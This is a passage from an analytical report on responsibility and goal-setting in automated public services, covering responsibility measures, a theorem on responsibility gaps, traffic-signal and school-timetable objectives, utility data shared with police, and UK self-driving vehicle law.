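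Across all six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. The model ranked the conditions very well, but its predictions were furthest off when the machine was much better than the person, which is the situation that worries people most about automation. The students trusted a good machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Most of them studied engineering, and they learned after every answer whether it was correct. Few people who supervise automated services get feedback that quickly, and evidence from real workplaces is needed to establish whether trusting the machine too little or too much is more common there.

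The students' ratings of how much they had contributed closely followed the measured shares, although their opinion of the machine affected the ratings more than their actual contribution did.

### A tank of milk

Managers may judge an operator's influence less accurately. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty, and pressing the button then ruins the milk.

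Even so, more than 99.9% of the alerts are correct. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. If an operator suspects a false alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Climbing up to look costs the factory 750 shekels in lost time when the alert turns out to be true, and flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share zero.

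The researchers then described an accident to five employees, in which an operator obeys a false alert on a busy morning and the factory loses 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the worker in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief considered him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people are too few to generalise from, but the employees' answers show how an operator might become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for following a reliable system.

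The managers had a point, though. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room. A full tank lasts about four hours, so one call to the supervisor would have shown that the alert was almost certainly false. The calculation left out this option and considered only flushing the tank or climbing up to look. A better screen might have prevented the argument by showing when each tank was last filled.

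### Judging a single event

The milk accident also shows why an average share cannot establish who was responsible on a particular day. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a later extension of the model, includes two measures for a single past interaction, intended to fill this gap. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, by Saad and Meyer, adapts the approach to decisions whose conditions change while people are making them.

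Other researchers ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. The answer depends heavily on how they put the question. For example, three hospital managers might vote by secret ballot, two to one, to buy a faulty program.

One method counts how many other things would have to change before a person's choice became decisive. If the number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N+1). Douer and Meyer describe this method but reject it for their own purpose. Either of the two managers who voted for the program could have reversed the result by voting the other way, so N is 0 and each is fully responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold a person responsible only if, at some point, that person could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. No manager could do that, so by that standard nobody is responsible. *Counterfactual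 Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group. It would assign half the responsibility to each of the two managers who voted for the program.

Naumov and Tao also prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure avoids responsibility gaps only if every possible course of events includes a moment when one person could have settled the matter either way. For example, a hospital director who may decide alone but passes the question to the three managers remains responsible for whatever they choose. The gap in the managers' vote does not depend on AI. Having the power to change the outcome is not enough if a person lacks the information to use it. Somebody who draws the short straw could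 have drawn the long one, but had no way of knowing which it was. The Dutch civil servants who saw a fraud score without the reasons behind it were in a similar position.

### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

If people can create such gaps by themselves, adding machines that act on their own might make some gaps impossible to close. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present this as a theorem, which they call the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. They imagine dividing responsibility for an outcome among everyone involved, people and AI systems alike, and set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division:

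1. **Attributability:** anyone who receives a share must have affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share may exceed the probability that they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size, so that responsibility does not dissolve into crumbs.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

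The theorem applies only where people and AI systems form a feedback loop. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic program passes its output to a program that recommends treatments, a doctor reviews the recommendations, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic program. What each of the three does depends partly on how the others respond.

It also requires a high degree of autonomy, which the paper calculates by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the AI does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the AI's beliefs that nobody could predict from the supervisor's beliefs. This fraction has the same form as Douer and Meyer's human share, with the roles reversed, so it has the same weakness. An AI that formed its beliefs at random would count as highly autonomous.

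According to the theorem, no division can satisfy all four axioms if the autonomy of every AI system in such loops exceeds 1 − 1/n. Here n is the number of participants in the smallest loop that contains both a person and an AI system, not the number in the whole organisation. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three, and 0.9 for ten.

Suppose that the loop has three participants and the autonomy is 0.8. Some outcomes depend only on the loop, and for these the first axiom rules out giving a share of responsibility to anyone outside it. The participants cannot foresee the result well, because it depends on machines whose behaviour is mostly unpredictable. The paper argues that each participant's foresight is at most 1 minus the autonomy, or 0.2, so the second axiom limits each share to 0.2. The three shares then add up to at most 0.6, but the fourth axiom requires a total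 of 1, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility is left unassigned. The third axiom plays no part in the proof.

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented cases. In the hospital case, the loop has an autonomy of 0.175, far below its threshold. A group of trading programs reaches 0.621, just below its threshold of 0.67, and if its autonomy rose to 0.70, a tenth of the responsibility would belong to no one. In a government office where officials review AI drafts and the programs don't respond to the officials' decisions, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. The paper also reports a perfect match between the theory and 3,000 simulated groups, but the simulations calculate the responsibility gap with the theorem's own formula, so they show only that the model is internally consistent.

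### Which axioms the law accepts

The argument depends mostly on the foreseeability bound, but the law does not limit responsibility in this way. Negligence law treats foreseeability as a threshold. Once a reasonable person would have foreseen a real risk of that kind of injury, the wrongdoer can owe the whole loss, even if the injury was unlikely. Under the second axiom, a motorist who runs a red light with a 1% chance of hitting anyone, and kills a cyclist, could bear at most 1% of the responsibility. Most of the rest might belong to no one, although the case involves neither AI nor a feedback loop.

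The motorist example also casts doubt on the claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Its proof assumes that the participants' limits add up to at least 1. The sum will often be lower for rare harms, and most of the accidents that people worry about in public services are rare.

The step that limits foresight to 1 minus the autonomy has another problem, because an outcome can be easy to predict even when the machine is not. If a junction is so crowded that a queue forms on at least nine days in ten whichever signal plan the software picks, everyone involved can foresee the queue, however unpredictable the software is. The limit of 0.2 therefore does not follow for outcomes that are likely whatever the software does.

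The law also departs from two of the other axioms. Employers commonly have to pay for their employees' negligence without proof that the employer's own conduct contributed to the accident, which conflicts with attributability. Completeness fails when everybody took proper care and the victim bears the loss. It also conflicts with joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga reasonably cite this rule as evidence that courts refuse to leave responsibility unassigned, but courts assign it by making each wrongdoer answerable for everything, which violates the second axiom. Ordinary moral judgement often works the same way. If two nurses both skip a safety check, each can be fully to blame even though the other was careless too.

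The theorem shows that if responsibility is a fixed quantity, if it belongs only to individuals who helped to cause the outcome, and if each can bear no more than they could foresee, then some of it will have no owner when the participants can foresee little. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that this problem disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The law already does something similar when it holds a hospital or a railway company responsible as an organisation. The theorem therefore does not show that victims of autonomous systems must go without compensation, or that nobody can be made to explain what happened.

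The paper's claim that better transparency and audits cannot remove the conflict depends partly on how it defines autonomy. Transparency makes an AI's beliefs easier to predict, which the paper counts as a reduction in autonomy. Transparency therefore can never help at a fixed level of autonomy, but it can still bring a real system below the threshold by reducing its autonomy.

Few public services are likely to reach the threshold. In a loop of three, every AI system would have to act more than two-thirds of the time outside the range its supervisor would approve, and most managers would switch off such a system long before that. But the threshold is too high for anyone who wants people to remain responsible, because AI systems can also hold shares of responsibility. With one doctor, two programs and an autonomy of 0.6, a division that satisfies the axioms may exist, but the doctor can bear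 at most 0.4. The programs would have to bear the rest, even though they cannot be fined or made to resign.

Feedback loops deserve attention even far below the threshold. The Dutch benefits program adjusted its weights based on the decisions of civil servants who were looking at its scores. If either the program or the civil servants made a mistake, the other could repeat it and so appear to confirm it. An agency can prevent this by having staff judge some cases without seeing the score, and retraining the program only on those cases.

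## Choosing the goals an automated service pursues

A councillor who votes on traffic policy takes no part in the thousands of signal changes that follow, so the councillor's share of each change, measured individually, would be close to zero. Human-centred design still gives people most of their role at this early stage, when they decide what the software should aim for. How much influence this gives them depends on how their decision is built into the software.

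### From a public wish to an objective

Software needs an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, with a weight for each competing interest. It cannot act on a wish such as "make the junction fair to everyone".

To set goals for automated traffic lights, a town might begin by listing the interests at stake at a junction, such as those of drivers, pedestrians, bus passengers and people who live beside the road. Any interest missing from the list has no effect on the lights. Engineers then choose a measure for each interest, such as seconds of waiting or grams of exhaust. Weights fix how much of one thing the town would give up for more of another. Hard limits rule out some results whatever the gain elsewhere. For example, an old man must always have enough time to cross, even if shortening that time would save a thousand drivers a second each. Finally, someone with the authority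 to do so approves the list, measures, weights and limits together.

Bertsimas and Delarue, in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, give a short objective for deciding which school each child should attend. They developed it with a Boston summer programme for students with special needs in mind. In simplified notation, the software looks for the lowest value of:

D + γC

D is the students' total distance from their schools, and C is the number of classrooms the district has to staff. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much extra distance the district will accept to avoid staffing one more classroom. The hard limits are that every student gets exactly one school, no class exceeds its capacity, and no school uses more rooms than it has. With a large γ, the district saves on staff and some children travel further. The district cannot calculate the right value of γ, because choosing it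 is a judgement about children's time and public money.

### One junction, two plans

Suppose 1,000 drivers and 300 pedestrians use a junction every hour, and the town has two signal plans. Under plan A, each driver waits 30 seconds and each pedestrian 60. Under plan B, each driver waits 40 seconds and each pedestrian 30.

If a driver's second counts as 1 and a pedestrian's second as w, plan A totals 30,000 + 18,000w and plan B totals 40,000 + 9,000w. When w is 1, plan A has the lower, better total, at 48,000 against 49,000. The plans tie when w is 10,000/9,000, or about 1.11, and above that plan B is better.

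A council that asked for the shortest total wait would get plan A and would have set w to 1, though it might believe it had not taken sides. Whoever sets the weight chooses the plan, so the town should publish that person's name along with the number. An elected councillor has a better claim to set it than an engineer, because traffic counts cannot establish whose time matters more. The engineer can help by reporting the weight at which the choice of plan changes. Here that weight is very close to 1, which councillors may want to know before they tell pedestrians that the computer found the best solution.

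Choices about measurement can have the same effect as a weight, and they are easier to miss.

| What the software adds up | Plan A | Plan B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's seconds, counted equally | 48,000 | 49,000 | A |
| Everyone's seconds, with a pedestrian's counting 1.5 times | 57,000 | 53,500 | B |
| The same, but sensors detect only 200 of the 300 pedestrians | 48,000 | 49,000 | A |
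| Everyone's wait squared, counted equally | 1,980,000 | 1,870,000 | B |

The crossing's sensors might detect only pedestrians who press the button. Undercounting the others would cancel out the council's vote to favour pedestrians. Squaring each waiting time would favour pedestrians if they tend to wait longer, because one 60-second wait would count as much as four 30-second waits. An engineer might square the times out of habit, and pedestrians would then gain without anyone having voted for it.

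A hard limit can make the weight irrelevant. If no pedestrian may wait longer than 45 seconds, the software has to reject plan A whatever w is.

The council also needs to know whether it is approving a plan or a rule. With equal weights, plan A has the lower total only when there are 333 or fewer pedestrians an hour. If a new school raises the number to 400, software that follows the rule will switch to plan B, which may surprise councillors who thought they had voted for plan A.

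### School start times in Boston

Many American school districts stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools each morning, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*. Moving one school's start time can therefore change the cost of busing students to others. In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better way to plan its buses, and the three researchers won it for MIT. Their routing software cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a paper by the designers and school officials.

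The district then used their methods to choose new start times. It wanted teenagers to start later, for the sake of their sleep, and younger children to get home before dark. It also wanted to support children with special needs, save money, and share the good start times more equally between racial groups.

The plan did very well by these measures. The share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the average share of elementary school students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. The designers estimated it would save $12 million a year. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes the effect on fairness in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Around 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the slot most families wanted. Under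 the old timetable, that slot was the most common one only among white students, and just 39% of them had it.

But about 85% of schools would have had to change their start times, by a median of one hour. Some young children's start time would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and some expected to pay for more after-school care. Others complained that teenagers would finish too late for jobs or activities.

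The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Once families saw the new times, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against them, and about 80 testified against the schedule. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule. He wrote to families that the changes had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

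The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at one meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Some probably wanted to keep their good start times. But two civil rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan, because lower-income families have less flexibility in their schedules. The district's measure of fairness took into account who got a good start time but not how hard it would be for a household to adapt, so a mother who cannot change her shift may be worse off with a start time that counts as an improvement.

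People drew different lessons from the defeat. Bertsimas later said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture", K-12 Dive reported. Joi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have preferred the new schedule on the whole if they had understood what it was optimising. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts asked him to co-sign an article urging policymakers to use algorithms more democratically. QUEST, a parents' group, asked in its 2017 post *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* why algorithms were being blamed for political decisions.

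Ito's explanation doesn't fit the civil rights groups very well, since they objected to the schedule's effects on families, not to its stated aims. Goodman's account is more convincing. She points out that the software could have given more weight to stability, especially for families with children at several schools, though this would have made the timetable less equal. Officials could have compared several such timetables before publishing one. It is hard to know whether families would have accepted any of them, because every version would have left some people worse off.

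Bertsimas and Delarue have since proposed a more modest use of their methods, in which a district uses a purely optimised plan as a baseline for judging current policies and working out new ones. They do not explicitly model families' preferences, and they think a district is unlikely to adopt such a plan in full. Boston took a similar approach in 2021, when it used a simplified version of their software to compare the costs of several scenarios for its summer programme and then chose one. The School Committee has also approved a policy that lists measurable objectives for future start times, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*.

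### What a service may do with its knowledge

Choosing goals also means deciding which uses of the data to forbid. An electricity company needs meter readings to bill customers, but hourly readings can also reveal when people go to sleep, shower or leave the house. Other organisations may want that information for purposes the customers never agreed to.

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company in California, gave police information about its customers' electricity use for more than a decade. Several times a year, police asked it to find homes that used a lot of electricity, which they treated as a possible sign of cannabis growing. SMUD searched the data of all 650,000 customers and passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented people who sued to stop the practice.

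Electricity use is a poor guide to cannabis growing. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD's own analysts admitted a high reading could come from air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house. The threshold for suspicion nevertheless fell steadily from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, says in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice, that one pushed his wheelchair aside to get in and search, and that nobody there has ever grown cannabis.

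California law forbids public utilities from disclosing customers' usage data, with narrow exceptions. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) relied on an exception for ongoing investigations. The Sacramento County Superior Court ruled against SMUD in November 2025 and issued its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) on 8 January. The court found that SMUD had broken the law by handing over names, addresses and electricity use in response to regular requests that covered whole zip codes. It ordered SMUD to stop producing such lists under this exception unless there is an ongoing investigation. It rejected a claim under the state constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief.

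Both sides have since argued over how much the customers won. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) credits them with ending an illegal surveillance programme and asks for about $2.1 million in fees. SMUD's *Motion to Strike Plaintiffs' Memo of Costs* (2026) calls their success limited. Both descriptions are partly right, because the customers got the order they most wanted, but it binds only one utility and depends on a statute that legislators could amend.

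EFF thinks the court misunderstood the constitutional claim, because SMUD searched detailed readings on behalf of the police and told them what it found, rather than only handing over records. In Society 5.0's terms, the police received something closer to knowledge than to data. A rule that protected only the raw readings would not have prevented this.

The case also shows how a legal limit can fail in practice. SMUD had drafted the request form itself and preprinted the words about an ongoing investigation, so a police officer could satisfy the law by filling in the form. The limit would have been more effective if a named employee had been required to see evidence of a particular crime and had the authority to refuse the request.

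Strict limits also have drawbacks. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024) describes the European rule that restricts personal data to the purposes for which an organisation collected them. It suggests that needing permission for new uses is one reason public bodies collect so much data and use so little of it. Society 5.0 depends on linking services, and a blanket ban would also block links that most people might welcome, such as a check on elderly residents whose electricity use suddenly drops in a heatwave. A city could allow this check by listing it as a purpose in advance, and could name who may add other purposes.

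### Ways of involving the public

Over 18 months, Boston's school district held 17 meetings and, including its other outreach, heard from about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. The MIT team made some adjustments to the plan in response. But the consultation didn't clearly show families how the new times would affect their own day, and few people can judge the weight given to a goal before they see its effect on their morning. Goodman suggests letting people try draft versions of the model and see how each change would disadvantage someone else.

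Officials doing an impact assessment have to work out who would gain and who would lose before a service starts. Boston's officials did this for racial groups, and the results supported the plan. But the officials could not tell from the results that civil rights groups would oppose it, because an assessment can only cover the effects that somebody thinks to measure.

A citizens' panel is a small group of residents, often chosen by lot, who hear evidence over several days and then make recommendations. In principle this suits the choice of weights, since a panel could examine ten timetables and debate the trade-offs in each. The case for such methods rests mostly on principle. *Human-centricity in AI governance*, an article by researchers in Finland, argues that "human-centred" policies tend to treat citizens as users of technology when they should also have a part in collective decisions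 about it. According to the article, wider participation should bring in more knowledge and make decisions more legitimate. These are good reasons to try panels, but not evidence that a panel has changed what a system optimises.

Barcelona's balcony sensors give residents a different kind of influence by letting them measure noise themselves. People who are tired of noise under their windows can document an interest that officials left off the list. The readings are useful in a campaign, but the city still decides whether to act on them.

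Governments can also ask people what they think of a design. Schmager and colleagues showed 20 people in Norway a prototype of a welfare service that used AI, and found them generally positive. The participants trusted their government, and were reassured that a human would stay in the loop and that the service would be open about its data and reasoning. But somebody else had chosen the service's purpose, and people in countries with less trust in government might react differently.

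The clearest evidence of public influence comes from people who opposed a system after officials had designed or launched it. Parents stopped the Boston timetable, and customers went to court to stop the Sacramento searches. Schmager and colleagues recount that Dutch courts found that a system that linked several data sources to detect welfare fraud violated citizens' rights. Such opposition can end a bad service, but it is a crude way to choose a goal. The Boston district learned that families disliked one timetable, but it learned much less about which one they would have accepted.

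### How the choice slips away

Software may pursue something other than the goal the public chose, often because its objective contains a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people want. In 2023 the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, used a contractor's software to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600, and the result was reportedly a "transportation disaster". If the stops stayed the same, each remaining route had about 22% more of them on average. The number of routes may be a fair proxy for cost, but it does not measure whether children get to school on time. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, concludes that what people choose to optimise typically matters more than how they optimise it.

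Suppliers can also end up setting the weights. Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, has developed school transport software for other districts and was at one point in talks with almost 30, according to INFORMS. Sharing good software makes sense, but a district that accepts a supplier's default settings may also accept the supplier's view of how much a teenager's sleep is worth compared with the cost of another bus. Buyers can ask for a list of the weights and the right to change them. If they want a way to explain or contest the results, they have to ask for that too. Boston's competition did not include this requirement, as Goodman notes, so the winners had no reason to build one.

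Sometimes nobody sets the weights, because the software infers them from past decisions. For example, operators may have adjusted the lights at the junction by hand for years and usually chosen something like plan A, because angry drivers phone the control room and pedestrians don't. Software that learns to imitate the operators will behave as if one second of a pedestrian's time were worth less than 1.11 seconds of a driver's. This weight appears nowhere in the settings, but an auditor could estimate it by giving the software pairs of plans and finding the point at which its choice switches from one to the other.

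Objectives can also become outdated. The Sacramento searches went on for more than a decade and stopped only after a lawsuit. At the junction, a care home might open beside the crossing a few years after the council's vote. The software would count the additional pedestrians, but it would still give a second of waiting in the rain the same weight as when most of the people crossing were young. The council could prevent this by making the weight expire after three years unless councillors vote to renew it, so that someone would have to go and look at the crossing again.

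## Self-driving vehicles and the transfer of the driver's duties

A driver steers, obeys traffic law, keeps the car insured and in good repair, and stops after a crash to give their details. Lawmakers could give all these duties to one person because somebody was always in the driving seat. Once software does the driving, they have to decide who takes over each duty, and the best choice for one may be a poor choice for another. For example, a remote company can be held responsible for how its software steers, but it can't easily notice that a child in the back has taken off her seatbelt.

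### How Britain divides the duties

Britain has written such a division into law in unusual detail. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) followed a four-year review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. It creates three roles:

- **Authorised self-driving entity:** the company, usually the car's maker or the software's developer, that answers for how the vehicle drives for as long as it is in use.
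- **User-in-charge:** a person who sits in the car and could take the controls, but is not controlling it because the self-driving feature is on.
- **Licensed operator:** the organisation that oversees journeys in which nobody on board needs to be able to drive.

The driver's duties can be transferred only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally by itself, meaning that nobody controls it or watches the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) and the government's explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe who would then hold each duty.

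| Driver's duty | Car with a user-in-charge | Car with no user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking | Self-driving entity, until a handover | Self-driving entity |
| Obeying traffic law | Self-driving entity for the car's driving; user-in-charge for tolls and some parking offences | Self-driving entity for the car's driving |
| Insurance | User-in-charge and registered keeper | Licensed operator for a fleet; possibly the owner of a private car |
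| Maintenance | User-in-charge for roadworthiness, loads and children's seatbelts; self-driving entity for software | Licensed operator for a fleet; possibly the owner of a private car |
| Helping after a crash | User-in-charge, whom the law still treats as the driver | Licensed operator |

Most of the duties go to whoever is able to carry them out. The arrangement also limits the problem of many hands, because an operator that hires other firms to repair its cars or staff its control room keeps the legal responsibility for overseeing the journey. It may work less well over time, since cars can outlast the companies that make them, and a self-driving entity that goes bankrupt cannot update its software. The department therefore expects to check that each company has enough money to keep the software up to date throughout the vehicle's life, though it has not decided what proof to require.

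### When the person in the car is immune

Suppose a woman lets her car drive itself along a motorway while she watches a film on its built-in screen. The car changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist. Under the Act, she is not guilty of dangerous or careless driving, because a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity also covers her if the car hands back control just before a crash that no careful and competent driver could have avoided.

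The user-in-charge must still be licensed, sober, awake and in the driving seat, and she may not use her phone. Moving to the back seat doesn't end these duties, because she legally remains the user-in-charge until someone else takes over or the feature is switched off.

She loses the immunity in four situations:

- The car has properly asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out.
- She has left the car parked or stopped in an illegal place.
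- The car has used a road without payment of a toll or charge.
- She has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to do so.

These exceptions seem fair, since each concerns something she could have done differently. The rule on proof is harsher, because if prosecutors charge her, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not ended. The best evidence will be the car's record of when it was driving itself and when it signalled her to take over. A motorist who cannot get or understand that record may be unable to use her immunity.

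The Act does not transfer the driver's criminal liability to the company. Regulators can fine a self-driving entity, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. They can also prosecute it for misleading them about safety or ignoring a formal notice. But if the software simply drives badly, it is possible that nobody has committed a driving offence. Parliament has accepted something close to the culpability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, in return for making the company answer to a regulator. This is reasonable if the regulator gets good information and uses its powers. The law commissions found that existing offences, including fraud and corporate manslaughter, did not cover every way that information could be false or withheld, so the Act adds new offences for lying about safety or concealing safety information.

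Individuals can still commit serious crimes involving these vehicles. Anyone who runs a car with no driver and no licensed oversight faces up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone. A user-in-charge who turns on the self-driving feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state faces the same maximum penalties.

### The handover

A self-driving car may need its user-in-charge to drive when it leaves the motorway or meets conditions it cannot handle. It then issues a transition demand, a timed request to take control. The Act requires that the person be able to perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled users, and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, signal when the time is up, and remain safe if nobody responds.

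The Act does not say how long the period should be. An international rule for automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop, and many countries use that as a benchmark. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds may be plenty for someone who has been looking out of the window, but too little for someone absorbed in a film who must suddenly deal with roadworks, rain and a lorry alongside. A newer draft of international rules leaves the duration to the manufacturer, who would have to justify it. The department has asked for evidence on whether to set a minimum and whether different situations need different periods.

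A user-in-charge who misses the deadline for taking over becomes answerable for the driving, even though they may not yet have grasped what is happening. The Act softens this a little by restoring their immunity if an offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with the missing response. A very short deadline could still make the user-in-charge a moral crumple zone, because they would be legally in control for the few seconds that matter.

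### A law that is only partly in force

None of these roles exists in practice yet. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until they have a statement of safety principles, and they consulted on a draft in the summer of 2026. The government expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027. Only some parts take effect earlier. For example, permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* dates the limits on advertising a car as self-driving to January 2027.

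The consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, including that vehicles should obey the Highway Code, respond early to hazards, stay within the limits of their design and interact safely with emergency services. The overall standard is that they should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is higher than the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

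Choosing this standard is a decision about goals, like a council's choice of weights for traffic lights. The law commissions had offered three options: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some people thought it too low for machines that never get tired. Manufacturers replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and the government worries that a higher standard would delay cars that could save lives.

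Ministers also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. With so few self-driving vehicles on British roads, it would take years to collect enough data to tell whether a fleet had met it. This is a sensible reason, but it means officials must judge safety by how a car behaves in tests, and the annual reports that the Act requires will have to show whether that was good enough. One principle would also rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a fleet that reduced total collisions but hit more cyclists might still fail. The draft does not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which the government has left to later rules.

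### London's supervised robotaxis

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars with a trained driver behind the wheel. They had approval for 15 vehicles. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies did not use the new permits for driverless services. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs, which must have a licensed driver who stays legally responsible throughout the journey. According to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, Transport for London said at the launch that no operator had yet begun the approval process for fully driverless taxis.

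The driver in one of these taxis fits none of the Act's roles. The software does most of the driving, so this is not an ordinary minicab. But the driver cannot be a user-in-charge, because nobody has authorised the car and the driver has to watch the road constantly. Bringing the Act fully into force would not change this by itself, since a car that needs someone ready to intervene at once fails the self-driving test. The government's rules for driverless pilots do not apply either, because the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) guidance for applicants excludes any vehicle that depends on a safety driver.

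The older *Code of Practice* for trials, last updated in 2023, remains in place. It makes the safety driver responsible for safe operation whether the car is in manual or automated mode. The driver must follow every rule that applies to other motorists, including exchanging insurance details after a collision. The code also makes the organisers responsible for running the trial safely. It recommends limits on the driver's hours, a way to detect inattention, and perhaps a second driver, all of which would have helped in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

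During a journalist's ride in a self-driving taxi, the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open on a narrow street. The taxi braked sharply, an alarm sounded, and the safety driver took control for a few seconds. Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* reports that Wayve later said it was confident its system would have coped. Wayve may well be right, but the driver had no time to find out. If the driver had waited and the car had hit the door, the driver would have come under legal scrutiny first. Safety drivers therefore have good reason to intervene too often, which conflicts with the company's interest in fewer interventions.

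The arrangement may also leave victims worse off. A 2018 law makes insurers pay for crashes that a car causes while driving itself, and victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The law counts a car as driving itself only if nobody controls it or needs to monitor it. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that the scheme probably doesn't cover these taxis while a driver is supervising them. An injured cyclist might then have to prove that the driver was negligent or the software defective. The cyclist could therefore have a harder claim than if the car had been empty, even though the driver was there to make it safer.

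### Does a supervising driver feel in control?

If the law keeps the supervising driver responsible, it matters whether the driver has, and feels, enough control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, with 24 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The participants wore virtual reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while the automation helped to steer. In every automated drive, the automation failed once without warning and turned the car towards a motorcyclist, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away.

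One study compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so each can sense what the other is doing. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. A driver who turns the wheel with more than a small force gets full control, and the automation takes over again once the driver has eased off for more than a second.

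Drivers under shared control reacted sooner to the failure, used less peak force, and kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist. This suggests that keeping a person's hands involved is safer than asking them to step in when needed. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, though, because the researchers had to identify the moment of reaction differently in the two modes.

The data supported one of the 15 predictions that George and colleagues had made about how drivers' behaviour would relate to the ratings they gave after each drive. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Since the car was following a path recorded in advance, the researchers take this as a sign that careful tuning can make people feel understood by a machine that does not adapt to them. A manufacturer could use such tuning to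 make driving easier, or to make people trust a car more than they should.

Unexpectedly, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report feeling more in control. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one, but they are not sure. If the effect is real, asking supervisors whether they feel in control is a poor way to check whether they are in control.

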